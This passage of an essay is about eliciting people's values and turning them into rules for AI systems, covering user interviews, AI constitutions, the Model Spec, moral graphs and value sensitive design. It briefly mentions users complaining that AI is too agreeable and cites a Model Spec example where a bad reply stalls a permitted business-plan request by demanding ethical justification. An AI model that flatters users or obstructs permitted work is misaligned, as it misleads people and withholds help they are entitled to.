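An interviewer could also have avoided the mistake by asking whether his country's security mattered to him. Casual chat is good for learning what people talk about, but it is a poor substitute for questions about things they take for granted.

By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies using it to make profiles of people's values.

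### Checking the labels

Human coders also disagree with each other. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, two coders gave identical specificity scores to only 53% of the answers, and their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites a comparison in which an AI's themes were 71% consistent with those of human analysts.

In a separate 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic had people label a sample of public chats and adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 80% of the time. Anthropic's main report on the 80,508 interviews doesn't include an agreement rate, and the details of the method are in an appendix.

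Even 80% agreement with human coders would not be enough for the rarer labels. Claude classified 6.7% of people as worried about AI escaping human control or causing extinction. If that share is correct, a classifier that never used the label would agree with a perfect human coder on 93.3% of interviews, and its kappa would be zero. Anthropic would need to publish a kappa for each label, ideally in each major language, because a classifier that works in English may miss a polite complaint in Korean.

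The results also depend on which part of the interview Claude classifies. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7% of people when Claude considered their answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it searched the whole interview for complaints that unreliable answers had led to poor decisions. Both figures could be correct. Limiting each person to one wish matters even more. Someone who wants to do better work and get home earlier holds two values, but Claude had to count one and drop the other. Letting it assign several wishes per person, as it did with concerns, would have avoided this.

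### What a larger sample adds

So many interviews are useful mainly because they reveal uncommon worries. About 3% of the Claude users, some 2,400 people, mentioned harm to children and other vulnerable groups. That is enough to study what kinds of harm they had in mind, whereas 13 interviews would probably have missed the subject. People could also answer in their own language, which few design teams can offer.

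A large sample doesn't correct for who chose to take part. With 80,508 people, chance would rarely shift a share of 20% by more than 0.3 percentage points, but everyone in the sample had a Claude account and was willing to spend ten minutes discussing AI. Claude judged 67% of them to be positive about AI. People who tried AI and gave it up are largely missing, as are people who are affected by AI but don't use it.

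The company also used its own product to ask people about products of that kind, which invites the same politeness as in the Bangalore interviews. Claude's users still criticised AI, and 10.8% complained that it is too agreeable. But people who distrust AI companies may have closed the invitation without reading it. In separate research on the American public, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted such companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

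The follow-up about what greater efficiency would make possible comes close to the "Why?" of a value-oriented interview. Most of the rest is more like an opinion survey with open answers. Nobody had to judge whether a particular feature was all right or not all right, and the interviewer did not change one detail at a time to find out where people's objections began. The regional percentages are also like survey results, except that a model chose people's answers for them.

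These studies also concern a technology that people already use, so they cannot help with the early side of the Collingridge dilemma. But people had less to imagine. Of those who mentioned AI's benefits for learning, 91% had experienced them, and 46% of those worried about losing thinking skills had seen it happen.

An AI interviewer could ask about features that don't exist yet. Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for turning people's values into guidance for AI, already uses a chatbot to ask people about particular situations. Anthropic could ask users whether Claude should be allowed to remember what they say about their mothers, then whether it should be allowed to bring the subject up a month later, and ask for their reasons. It could also ask some of the mothers the same questions.

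## From elicited values to rules for an AI system's behaviour

Answers to such questions would show Anthropic what people mind, but somebody would still have to turn those answers into rules. Suppose most mothers said that Claude should never bring up what their children had told it about them. If a son complained about his mother last month and now wants help with a speech for her birthday, somebody has to decide whether Claude should ignore everything he said. Developers settle such questions in a behaviour specification, a document or data structure stating how an AI system should act. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

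### Values, norms and requirements

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes the translation as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. He uses "norm" for any statement of what a person or a design ought to do, not just for rules that members of a group expect each other to follow. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens should have enough room, and a requirement is a minimum floor area per bird.

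The designer makes each level more specific than the one above by adding when it applies, what it should achieve and how. Each level also has to serve the one above, so anybody can challenge a requirement by asking whether it does. For example, a farmer could meet a minimum-area requirement by keeping hens in a cage with enough space but nowhere to perch, and the birds might still be miserable.

Suppose the older woman who wanted to keep her new friend to herself has a talking assistant instead of a monitor. It runs on a language model, notices who comes to the door and answers her son's messages. Its developers might work down from her interview like this:

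| Level | Text | Judgement that no interview supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Her objection is about privacy, not independence |
| Norm | Do not reveal who visits her | The rule applies to everybody, although she spoke only of her family |
| Requirement | If a relative asks, report that a visitor came but give no name | Leaving out the name is enough to hide who it was |
| Exception for emergencies | If she is hurt and can't answer, tell the ambulance crew who is with her | Her safety matters more than her privacy, and a fall counts as an emergency |
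| Exception for requests | If she asks the assistant to tell her son who came, tell him | Her request counts even if her son is standing beside her |

The requirement also has to cover wrong guesses. If the son asks "Was it George?", an assistant that says "no" when he is wrong and "I can't tell you" when he is right reveals when he has guessed correctly. It has to refuse to answer in both cases. The developers can work this out without asking her, because it follows from what she wants.

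Another interview could settle some of the other judgements. She can say whether the ambulance crew may know about George, and whether her son may know once she is in hospital. It is harder to ask her how sure the assistant must be that she has fallen. Suppose that failing to call for help in a real emergency would be 20 times as bad as revealing George's name for nothing. If p is the probability that she has fallen, the assistant should speak up when

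p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the emergency were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. An interviewer could ask her for the ratio, and people's ratios seem steadier than their sums of money, as the comparison of 34 causes of death showed. But she would be guessing about an accident she has never had.

The developers must also decide whose instructions come first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The son may have bought the assistant and written "always tell me who visited" in its settings. If the developers give his settings more authority than his mother's spoken wishes,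 her interview will have no effect on what he learns.

### An engineering standard

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 is an international standard for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. It began as IEEE 7000, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021. Sarah Spiekermann, one of the two researchers behind the study with the smart teddy bear, helped to develop it. A team that follows the standard goes through these steps:

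1. It describes the planned system, the setting where people will use it and the people it may affect.
2. It elicits values from stakeholders, with questions based on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and ranks them.
3. It turns the most important values into *ethical value requirements*, and these into requirements for the system.
4. It looks for ways in which the system could still harm a value, and chooses measures against them.

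The team keeps records throughout so that an outsider can trace a feature back to the value behind it. For the assistant, an ethical value requirement might be that the resident controls who learns about her visitors. A system requirement might be that the assistant sends no name until she has agreed aloud. An outsider could see from the records that the developers added the words "until she has agreed aloud", which is useful if she later says she never wanted to be asked in front of George.

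Stakeholders can help with the ranking in step 2, but somebody still has to combine their answers. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) see a need for more practical mechanisms than such standards contain. They propose turning values into prioritised goals for self-driving vehicles, and the goals into rules that limit what a vehicle may do. Developers begin with rough guesses about people's values, use a computer model to find encounters where those values conflict, and show the encounters to the people concerned.

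In an example from Rakow and colleagues, a vehicle passes a cyclist at a legal distance that still feels too close. By varying the light and the road surface, the developers might learn that splashing and noise matter as well as distance. This is a sensible way to find cases that a storyteller would miss. But Rakow and colleagues also suggest rules such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A cyclist can explain why spray is unpleasant, but has no basis for setting that threshold at half rather than a third.

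A team also has to check whether the finished system follows its rules. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, turn stakeholders' concerns into named, measurable properties. In their example, a rail company wants to use AI to screen job applicants, and the question "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?" becomes "accountability". The label is much vaguer than the question, so the team needs a definition and indicators that preserve the original concern. For the home assistant, the team could have testers play the son and count how often they manage to find out who came.

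### Value dams and flows

Interviews with many residents will produce conflicting rules. Developers could choose among them with value dams and flows, the method from the implant study. It first discards any option that even a few stakeholders strongly reject, then favours those that many like. The method works for policies as well as technical features. Friedman and colleagues describe a project at a large software organisation that used it to choose the features of a shared store of code and knowledge, along with the rules for using the store. The researchers who studied parents and teenagers used the method to decide when a phone should not collect certain data about a teenager at all.

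Friedman and colleagues regard the right threshold as an open question, and an example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it, even within the usual 7–10%. Suppose 200 people, of whom 150 are older residents and 50 are relatives, judge five rules for the assistant:

| What the assistant does | Strongly object | Like |
|---|---|---|
| Gives relatives the visitor's name | 62 (31%) | 70 (35%) |
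| Tells relatives nothing | 18 (9%) | 60 (30%) |
| Reports that somebody came, without a name | 8 (4%) | 96 (48%) |
| Asks the resident each time what to report | 15 (7.5%) | 124 (62%) |
| Sends a weekly count of visits | 24 (12%) | 80 (40%) |

With a threshold of 10%, 20 strong objections remove a rule. This removes giving the name and sending a weekly count, and asking the resident each time wins easily. With a threshold of 7%, 14 objections are enough, so asking the resident is also removed and only the report without a name is left. Fifteen people have then overruled 124, and the result would have been different if two of the 15 had felt a little less strongly.

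The veto is deliberate, and there is a good case for it. A resident with a violent son may be one of very few people who strongly object to a rule, and she has far more to lose than those who find it convenient. But people can also object strongly for poor reasons. Suppose 12 of the 15 objectors are relatives who don't think their parents should decide what the family knows. They are 24% of the relatives, while the other three are 2% of the residents. If the developers counted residents alone, the rule would pass at either threshold.

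Fourteen people who strongly objected to all five rules could also eliminate every rule at the 7% threshold, and the assistant would still have to do something when the son asked. It would be better for the developers to interview strong objectors than to give them an automatic veto. The developers might then find that one setting for residents in danger and another for everyone else would satisfy nearly all the objectors.

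### Moral Graph Elicitation

Another way to handle conflicts is to ask people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI supported the work through the Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

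Each participant chose one of three prompts that somebody might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent wants to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and in the third, somebody asks what weapons rioters used at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

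Klingefjord and colleagues build on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria we use in choosing and care about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value. They define a value more precisely as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, where the person sees paying attention to them as part of living well.

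The chatbot wrote each value on a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. "Honesty" could lead to several cards, because one person checks how strong the evidence is, another watches for words the listener could misunderstand, and a third notices whether a statement feels true to who they are. When people offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made or about somebody they admired. 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

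GPT-4 then wrote stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and participants said whether this person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew a link from the less wise value to the wiser one for that context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if links lead to it from other highly ranked values.

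The "Informed Autonomy" card was the most common among women who had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one value and one prompt.

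They judge the moral graph by six criteria for a good target in training a model:

- *Fine-grained*: it gives clear guidance for particular situations.
- *Generalizable*: it also helps in situations that nobody was asked about.
- *Scalable*: it gets wiser as more people take part.
- *Robust*: outsiders with money or influence can't easily manipulate it.
- *Legitimate*: the people whom the model affects recognise and endorse its values.
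- *Auditable*: people can trace where a value came from and which one guided a reply.

The evidence is best for legitimacy. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. The method also did better on such questions than two online votes the researchers ran for comparison. The evidence that the cards generalize is weaker. Participants accepted cards from other prompts 38.3% of the time and cards from their own prompt 38.2%. This may mean that the cards were widely useful, or that people approved of anything that sounded kind and thoughtful.

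The links depend heavily on GPT-4, because it was told to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Since people in the park defended opinions they had just rejected, some participants might have accepted the opposite story just as readily. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could measure this effect by showing half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

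The study left training a model to future work. It suggested that a trainer could look up the highest-ranked value for each context, then have people or another model rate replies by how well they followed it. The 89.1% therefore measures what people thought of the process, and nobody had yet seen how a chatbot trained this way would answer the girl. OpenAI's later work on public input also started from specific prompts, but it had people rank replies and rate criteria instead of building a moral graph.

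### Public input to Claude's constitution

One earlier project had also trained a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Deep Ganguli, Saffron Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that looks for statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. The participants wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a public constitution, then trained one model on it and another on a constitution written by Anthropic.

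*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the model with the public's principles showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal or even superior, and presents this as a step towards more democratic training. The experiment is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but much weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public asked. To test that, the researchers could have shown participants unlabelled replies from both models and asked which followed their principles better.

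Klingefjord and colleagues quote statements that the process ranked highly, including that the AI should be fun, should not give advice, and should always do the right thing. None of these would help an assistant decide what to tell the woman's son. People who disagree about what is right can all vote for doing the right thing, so a search for common ground tends to favour vague wording.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process gives no formal guarantees, and recommends treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election among values. If 1,000 people choose ten principles this way and at least 100 of them support the same candidate principle, some voting rules guarantee that at least one of those 100 will approve of a principle that is chosen. Such an election protects small groups by getting some of what they want into the text, whereas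 value dams let them block a rule. The election could also select two principles that contradict each other.

The project had a small effect on the constitution Anthropic used in its products. For the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution that mostly explains the company's reasons to Claude, and reported that it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Expert comments can improve a draft, but they can't replace asking the people the rules will affect. The 80,508 interviews asked about hopes and concerns, so the answers would also have to be translated into rules before they could change the constitution's wording.

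Even a finished constitution needs further translation before training. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the new constitution into 329 criteria. Each has a definition, a scoring scale, guidance for the grader and the passage it came from, so a reader can check whether it is faithful to the text. The researchers then set each criterion's initial weight using feedback from an AI, rather than from the public or the constitution itself. These weights determine how much discretion counts against helpfulness when the two conflict, and they could affect a reply more than the wording of any single principle.

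### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI has changed its specification more directly in response to public views. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

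The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

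OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked these against people's explanations. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Nobody showed the participants the final proposals. A few follow-up interviews would have been an easy way to find out whether OpenAI had understood them.

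OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. It rejected a proposal for political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

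OpenAI's argument about political content is reasonable. Someone who ranks four versions of one leaflet can't see what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million, each written for its reader. But the argument also shows how limited the participants' influence was. They judged single replies, and the company decided how to weigh those judgements against dangers the participants had never been asked to consider.

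### Criteria written by the public

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published more of the reasons behind the rankings in *CoVal* (January 2026). For every prompt, participants had also rated six criteria for a good reply, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the collection had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria resemble the answers an interviewer gets by asking "Why?", except that nobody could follow up on an unclear one.

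The researchers also made a short version, with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The short version drops both criteria and keeps four that are easier to combine, such as the business advantages of women in leadership and a warning about the legal risks. A model can follow such a list more easily, but the list no longer shows the tension between the participants' values.

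The full version keeps the conflicting criteria and gives each a weight:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore counts as much as one that a single person rated 10. Suppose 14 people rate a criterion 4 and two rate it −10. The average is 2.25, so the formula still counts the criterion as something to do, but value dams would remove it because 12.5% of the raters gave it −10. No participant chose between these ways of counting.

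To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria predict a crowd's preferences much better than an individual's. That is enough for choosing a default, but an older woman would still need a way to change it in her own home.

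### Measuring a change in behaviour

None of this shows that OpenAI's models now behave differently because of what the public said. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well models follow the Spec as a whole, using 596 prompts that test 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur.

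Better compliance could have many causes besides new wording. OpenAI credited most of an earlier improvement to better training and only some to changes in policy. The wording may also have less effect than intended, because training can't cover every situation and a model may learn the right answer for the wrong reason.

A direct test would be fairly simple. OpenAI could train one copy of a model on the old wording and another on the new, then give both the prompts on which people had disagreed with the Spec. The original participants would rank the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If they didn't prefer the new model's replies, either the new wording hadn't captured what they meant or the model hadn't learned to follow it.

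### Users who judge and correct the rules

Many rules never appear in a public specification. The company that sells the home assistant would probably write a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that usually take precedence over what the user says. Companies can change these prompts overnight. In July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within a week, adding and removing instructions about political incorrectness.

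Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, sorted the instructions in real system prompts by topic and asked 109 people what they thought of them. Participants most wanted the prompts to reflect privacy and freedom from bias. An overwhelming majority wanted to know what the prompts contained, and the control they wanted depended on which behaviour an instruction governed. Rules already in use are good material for a value-oriented interview because people can object to the exact words. If the woman could read "report all visits to the account holder", she would not need to imagine anything. But most users never see their system prompt, and a survey can't show how many would read it if they could.

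People also notice problems during use that no specification covered. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers who used language models in their work kept a diary for two weeks, recording moments when a reply didn't fit the situation. The participants then met in workshops of about three hours to discuss which values had been at risk and design ways to intervene.

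The participants seldom experienced these moments as violations of an ethical principle. More often, the model had given an unexpected answer, failed at a task or behaved in a socially awkward way. They connected these moments to values such as research integrity and sustainability only in the workshops. Asking users to report unethical behaviour would therefore miss much of what the diaries contain. The participants' ideas for intervening included sliders, maps of how the model had understood them, and not using the model for some tasks.

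The 12 participants came from the researchers' own academic networks and were experts in the work the model did for them, so they could tell when a summary distorted a paper. The woman with the assistant, however, may never find out that it described George to her son, in which case she could not record it in a diary. The workshops also produced ideas for controls but did not test whether a model would respond to them as people intended.

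### What stakeholders can and can't supply

The Model Spec contains hard rules, which apply whatever users or developers want, and defaults, which they can override. For grey areas, it lists considerations, such as whether the model could undo an action. It also gives short examples, usually with a good and a bad reply. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply starts on the plan, and the bad one begins by asking for an ethical justification.

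Stakeholders could supply many more of these examples. The story of Paul and Ben could become an example in which a father asks an assistant to summarise his son's private messages and to keep quiet about it. Stories can also identify people who are affected by a rule but never talk to the assistant, like George, or Jon in Paul's story. A shaded floor plan yields exceptions that are easy to write down, such as that the assistant must not listen in the kitchen. Interviews add the conditions under which a judgement changes and the reason for the judgement, which can be more useful than the rule itself. For example, "Don't name visitors" doesn't cover phone calls, but a model that is also told the woman thinks her friendships are none of her family's business could infer that it shouldn't tell her son who rang.

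Priorities are much harder to get from such material. Her interview shows that privacy matters more to her than her family's curiosity. The heart patients cared more about help in an emergency than about keeping attackers out. Neither result shows how much privacy should count against safety in the next case, and more interviews would add cases but no common scale. Developers could fit weights to a large collection of judgements, but the weights would depend on which cases they had collected. If half the cases were about falls, safety would look very important. Developers who set weights this way should publish the mix of cases along with the weights.

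People also can't judge situations that nobody has thought of. Suppose in its second year the assistant hears George ask the woman for her bank card, for the third time that month. Under the rule about visitors, it should keep quiet, and the exception for emergencies doesn't apply because nobody is hurt. Her reason for the rule doesn't show what the assistant should do either, since she gave it when she thought of George only as good company. The developers could later ask her and other residents about money and add another exception, but the assistant has to decide what to do before anybody has asked.

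## Whose values count

Suppose the developers had foreseen that George might ask for the bank card, and had asked everyone involved what the assistant should do. The woman might say that her money is her own business. Her son would want to know at once, and George would rather the assistant didn't listen. Interviews would reveal this disagreement but not whose answer the assistant should follow.

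The argument for basing an AI's behaviour on such answers goes roughly like this:

1. People whom an AI's behaviour affects have a claim to be heard about it.
2. Stories, sketches and interviews reveal what those people value.
3. Therefore the AI should serve the values they reveal.

The second premise assumes that people have fairly settled values, which is only partly true. Even if it were entirely true, the first premise and the step to the conclusion would still need defending.

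### The claim to be heard

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. So being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it. An AI company could make the same argument about its product, and so could the son who paid for his mother's assistant.

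But a claim to be heard is much weaker than a claim to a vote. Nozick's example also differs because the woman is deciding about her own life and her suitors can look elsewhere. An AI company makes decisions about other people's lives, and some of those people can't avoid its system. A job applicant, for example, can't choose which model an employer uses to summarise her letter. People in that position have the strongest claim to be heard.

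Another objection is that most people know too little about AI to say how it should behave, but they do know what would hurt or embarrass them. If nobody asks them, developers rely on their own values instead. According to *Desired behaviors*, a review of how ethics entered machine learning, researchers at Anthropic chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria in 2021, saying that the words were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted from an aligned AI. Other companies adopted the criteria with small changes. The review calls the researchers' justification circular, which is fair, but it doesn't follow that the public would have chosen better.

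### Finding the people to ask

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can. Designers should then give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly if there is a moral issue, or to large groups that it affects somewhat. They should also give reasons for leaving anyone out.

The stakeholders who would be harmed most seriously may not be the largest group. Suppose a home monitor would seriously harm 200 live-in carers, whose employers could use it to watch them, and would mildly annoy 100,000 delivery drivers. If the designers count a serious harm as 100 times as bad as an annoyance, the drivers come first, by 100,000 to 20,000. If they count it as 1,000 times as bad, the carers come first, by 200,000 to 100,000. The ranking depends on a moral judgement that the designers make before they have talked to anyone,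 so it would be safer to interview a few people from both groups before deciding.

A designer's own list of stakeholders will also have gaps, which other people can help fill using Stakeholder Tokens, a method from value sensitive design. Each participant labels wooden dolls, about six centimetres tall, to represent everyone with a stake in an issue, then arranges the dolls on a large sheet of paper and draws the relationships between them. The researcher asks who is missing and may ask the participant to act out a short scene with the dolls.

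In 2016 the method's developer tried it with 27 people in Washington state who had counselled dying patients. The subject was medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug that a terminally ill patient can choose to take. The participants wrote 341 labels, which the researcher sorted into 21 categories. They named morticians, medical examiners, artists and the military as well as doctors and patients. They tended to put those they considered central in the middle of the sheet and the rest near the edge. A central stakeholder need not be a direct one, since a dying man's daughter may never touch the drug but few people would put her at the edge.

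It is hard to say how much the dolls helped, because nobody made an ordinary list for comparison. Patients and their families did not take part in this first trial, so the results show only which people counsellors think of.

Participants listing the stakeholders of a home monitor would eventually run out of people to add. A general-purpose AI model can affect the person whose reference it drafts, the patient whose notes it summarises, the pupil whose essay it marks, anyone it answers questions about by name, an illustrator who loses commissions and a voter who reads a leaflet it wrote. Almost everybody is an indirect stakeholder of such a model, so the category doesn't help a researcher decide whom to interview.

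The political philosopher Robert Goodin found the same problem in democratic theory. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, one would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a say about everything.

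Developers can further narrow down which stakeholders to consult by asking about one behaviour at a time. If the question is what a model may reveal about a private person, those with the most at stake include people hiding from a violent former partner, and a researcher could reach some of them through a refuge. But developers will probably choose behaviours they already worry about.

Companies should also ask people who aren't their customers. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Public Record, a survey in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of those who didn't use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The study of 80,508 Claude users could not have shown this difference, because everyone in it used AI.

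### People and animals who can't be interviewed

When stakeholders can't take part, Friedman and colleagues recommend finding representatives from the same group or, if that is impossible, advocates. Researchers shouldn't turn to advocates too quickly, since even preschool children have answered questions about a robotic dog. A four-year-old can say whether it is all right to hit a talking bear, but not whether a company may keep recordings of her into adulthood.

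Advocates can be wrong about what others want. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hen cages, because it expected the wire to be uncomfortable. When Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to a heavier mesh. The experiment elicited the hens' preferences without words, but it could only rank the floors on offer, and the hens might have liked grass much better.

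Nobody can offer future people a choice. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living there in 2060. The exercise may make people take their descendants more seriously, but their answers are still evidence of what people cared about in 2015. A widely used AI could also influence what later generations value, so their approval of it would be weak evidence that it had treated them well.

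### From what people value to what a system should do

Suppose every relative in a study thinks that an eighty-year-old widow shouldn't have a male friend, and wants the assistant to tell them if she has one. Even if the researchers recorded this view accurately and agreed perfectly on how to code it, it wouldn't follow that the assistant should tell the relatives.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that value sensitive design has no method for telling moral values apart from people's wishes and whims. Jacobs and Huldtgren add in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018) that it risks the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what people should value from what they do value. Evidence that everyone holds a value would not show that they should, because everyone could be wrong.

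Jacobs and Huldtgren want each project to adopt an ethical theory openly at the start. They consider three kinds:

- *Top-down theories* apply one general principle, such as producing the most happiness, to every case. The principle is often too abstract to settle what an assistant should say about a visitor.
- *Bottom-up approaches* compare a new case with cases on which people already agree. But somebody needs a principle to decide which cases are alike.
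- *Mid-level theories* offer a small set of principles for one field, which people with different philosophies can share.

They favour mid-level theories. The best-known example comes from medical ethics and has four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Designers make each principle more specific by stating who must do what, when and how. Respect for autonomy might become "only the resident decides who learns about her visitors, as long as she is able to decide".

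This rule gives the developers a reason to refuse the relatives. It is less helpful when George asks for the bank card, because respecting the woman's autonomy then conflicts with protecting her from harm. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people weigh such principles differently. The mother could appeal to autonomy and the son to protection from harm without getting any closer to agreement.

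The founders of value sensitive design had a partial answer before these criticisms appeared. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn distinguished moral obligations, such as not deceiving people, from values that make someone a better person without being obligatory, such as friendliness. In their view, designers must attend to the obligations but can choose whether to attend to the other values. This partly separates morality from whims, but designers still need a way to establish what the obligations are. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) leaves open whether the approach should commit to one ethical framework.

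Some projects have chosen their own ethical theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibilities, for healthcare robots, and Mary Cummings used just war theory for a hypothetical weapons system. This flexibility is sensible, since just war theory offers little guidance on patient care. But a team could pick whichever theory supports the product it already wanted to build. Naming the theory before the first interview, as Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend, makes that harder.

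The argument for elicitation can manage with less than a complete theory. It needs a moral premise to connect the interview with the rule:

1. An assistant should not tell relatives about a resident's friendships against her wishes.
2. The woman does not want her son to know about George.
3. Therefore the assistant should not tell her son about George.

An interview can supply the second line, but the first needs a moral argument. The relatives' case would need the premise that an assistant should report a widow's friends whenever her family wants it to. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down. If developers published such premises along with their rules, critics would have something specific to dispute.

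### On whose terms

Their own culture influences the people who write these premises. The founders of value sensitive design held that some values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Alan Borning and Michael Muller objected in 2012 that people who believe this sometimes come to believe that their own group is the guardian of those values and should impose them on others. They wanted value sensitive design to take no official position on whether values are universal, so that researchers could defend their own views in each project.

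Even if no values are universal, people can criticise a country where employers film their servants' bedrooms. They need only a good argument that the filming wrongs the servants. By Jacobs and Huldtgren's reasoning, a survey of whether every culture values privacy could neither supply that argument nor refute it.

A more practical danger is that researchers will read a familiar value into an answer when the participant meant something else. In *Whose Value-Sensitive Design?* (2011), Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley studied long-distance relationships in an Arab cultural context. They used ethnography, the close study of people's everyday lives, to get some distance from their own values, and took their themes from what they observed instead of from a published list of values.

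Suppose a woman in such a study makes sure her parents can't hear her calls to her fiancé. A coder using the manual from the plaza study would probably classify this as privacy. But if she is mainly protecting her family's reputation, she might want an app that lets her sister join the calls rather than a more private one.

Borning and Muller also complained that researchers write in a disembodied voice, as if nobody had chosen the questions. They asked researchers to describe their own backgrounds and values. Friedman and colleagues quote a good example from a project on the international tribunal for Rwanda. The team describes its North American members, who included designers, lawyers and videographers, and its Rwandan members, who were counsellors and interpreters with experience of healing after conflict. It also says the work was independent of the Rwandan government and the tribunal.

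Readers can use such a statement to guess what the team may have missed, but it doesn't correct the omission. The designers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, went further by holding regular design reviews. They personally leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development and other concerns even-handedly, and they used the reviews to check that it did. An AI company that interviews people about its own product could similarly have outsiders review the questions and the coding of the answers.

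### Consultation without control

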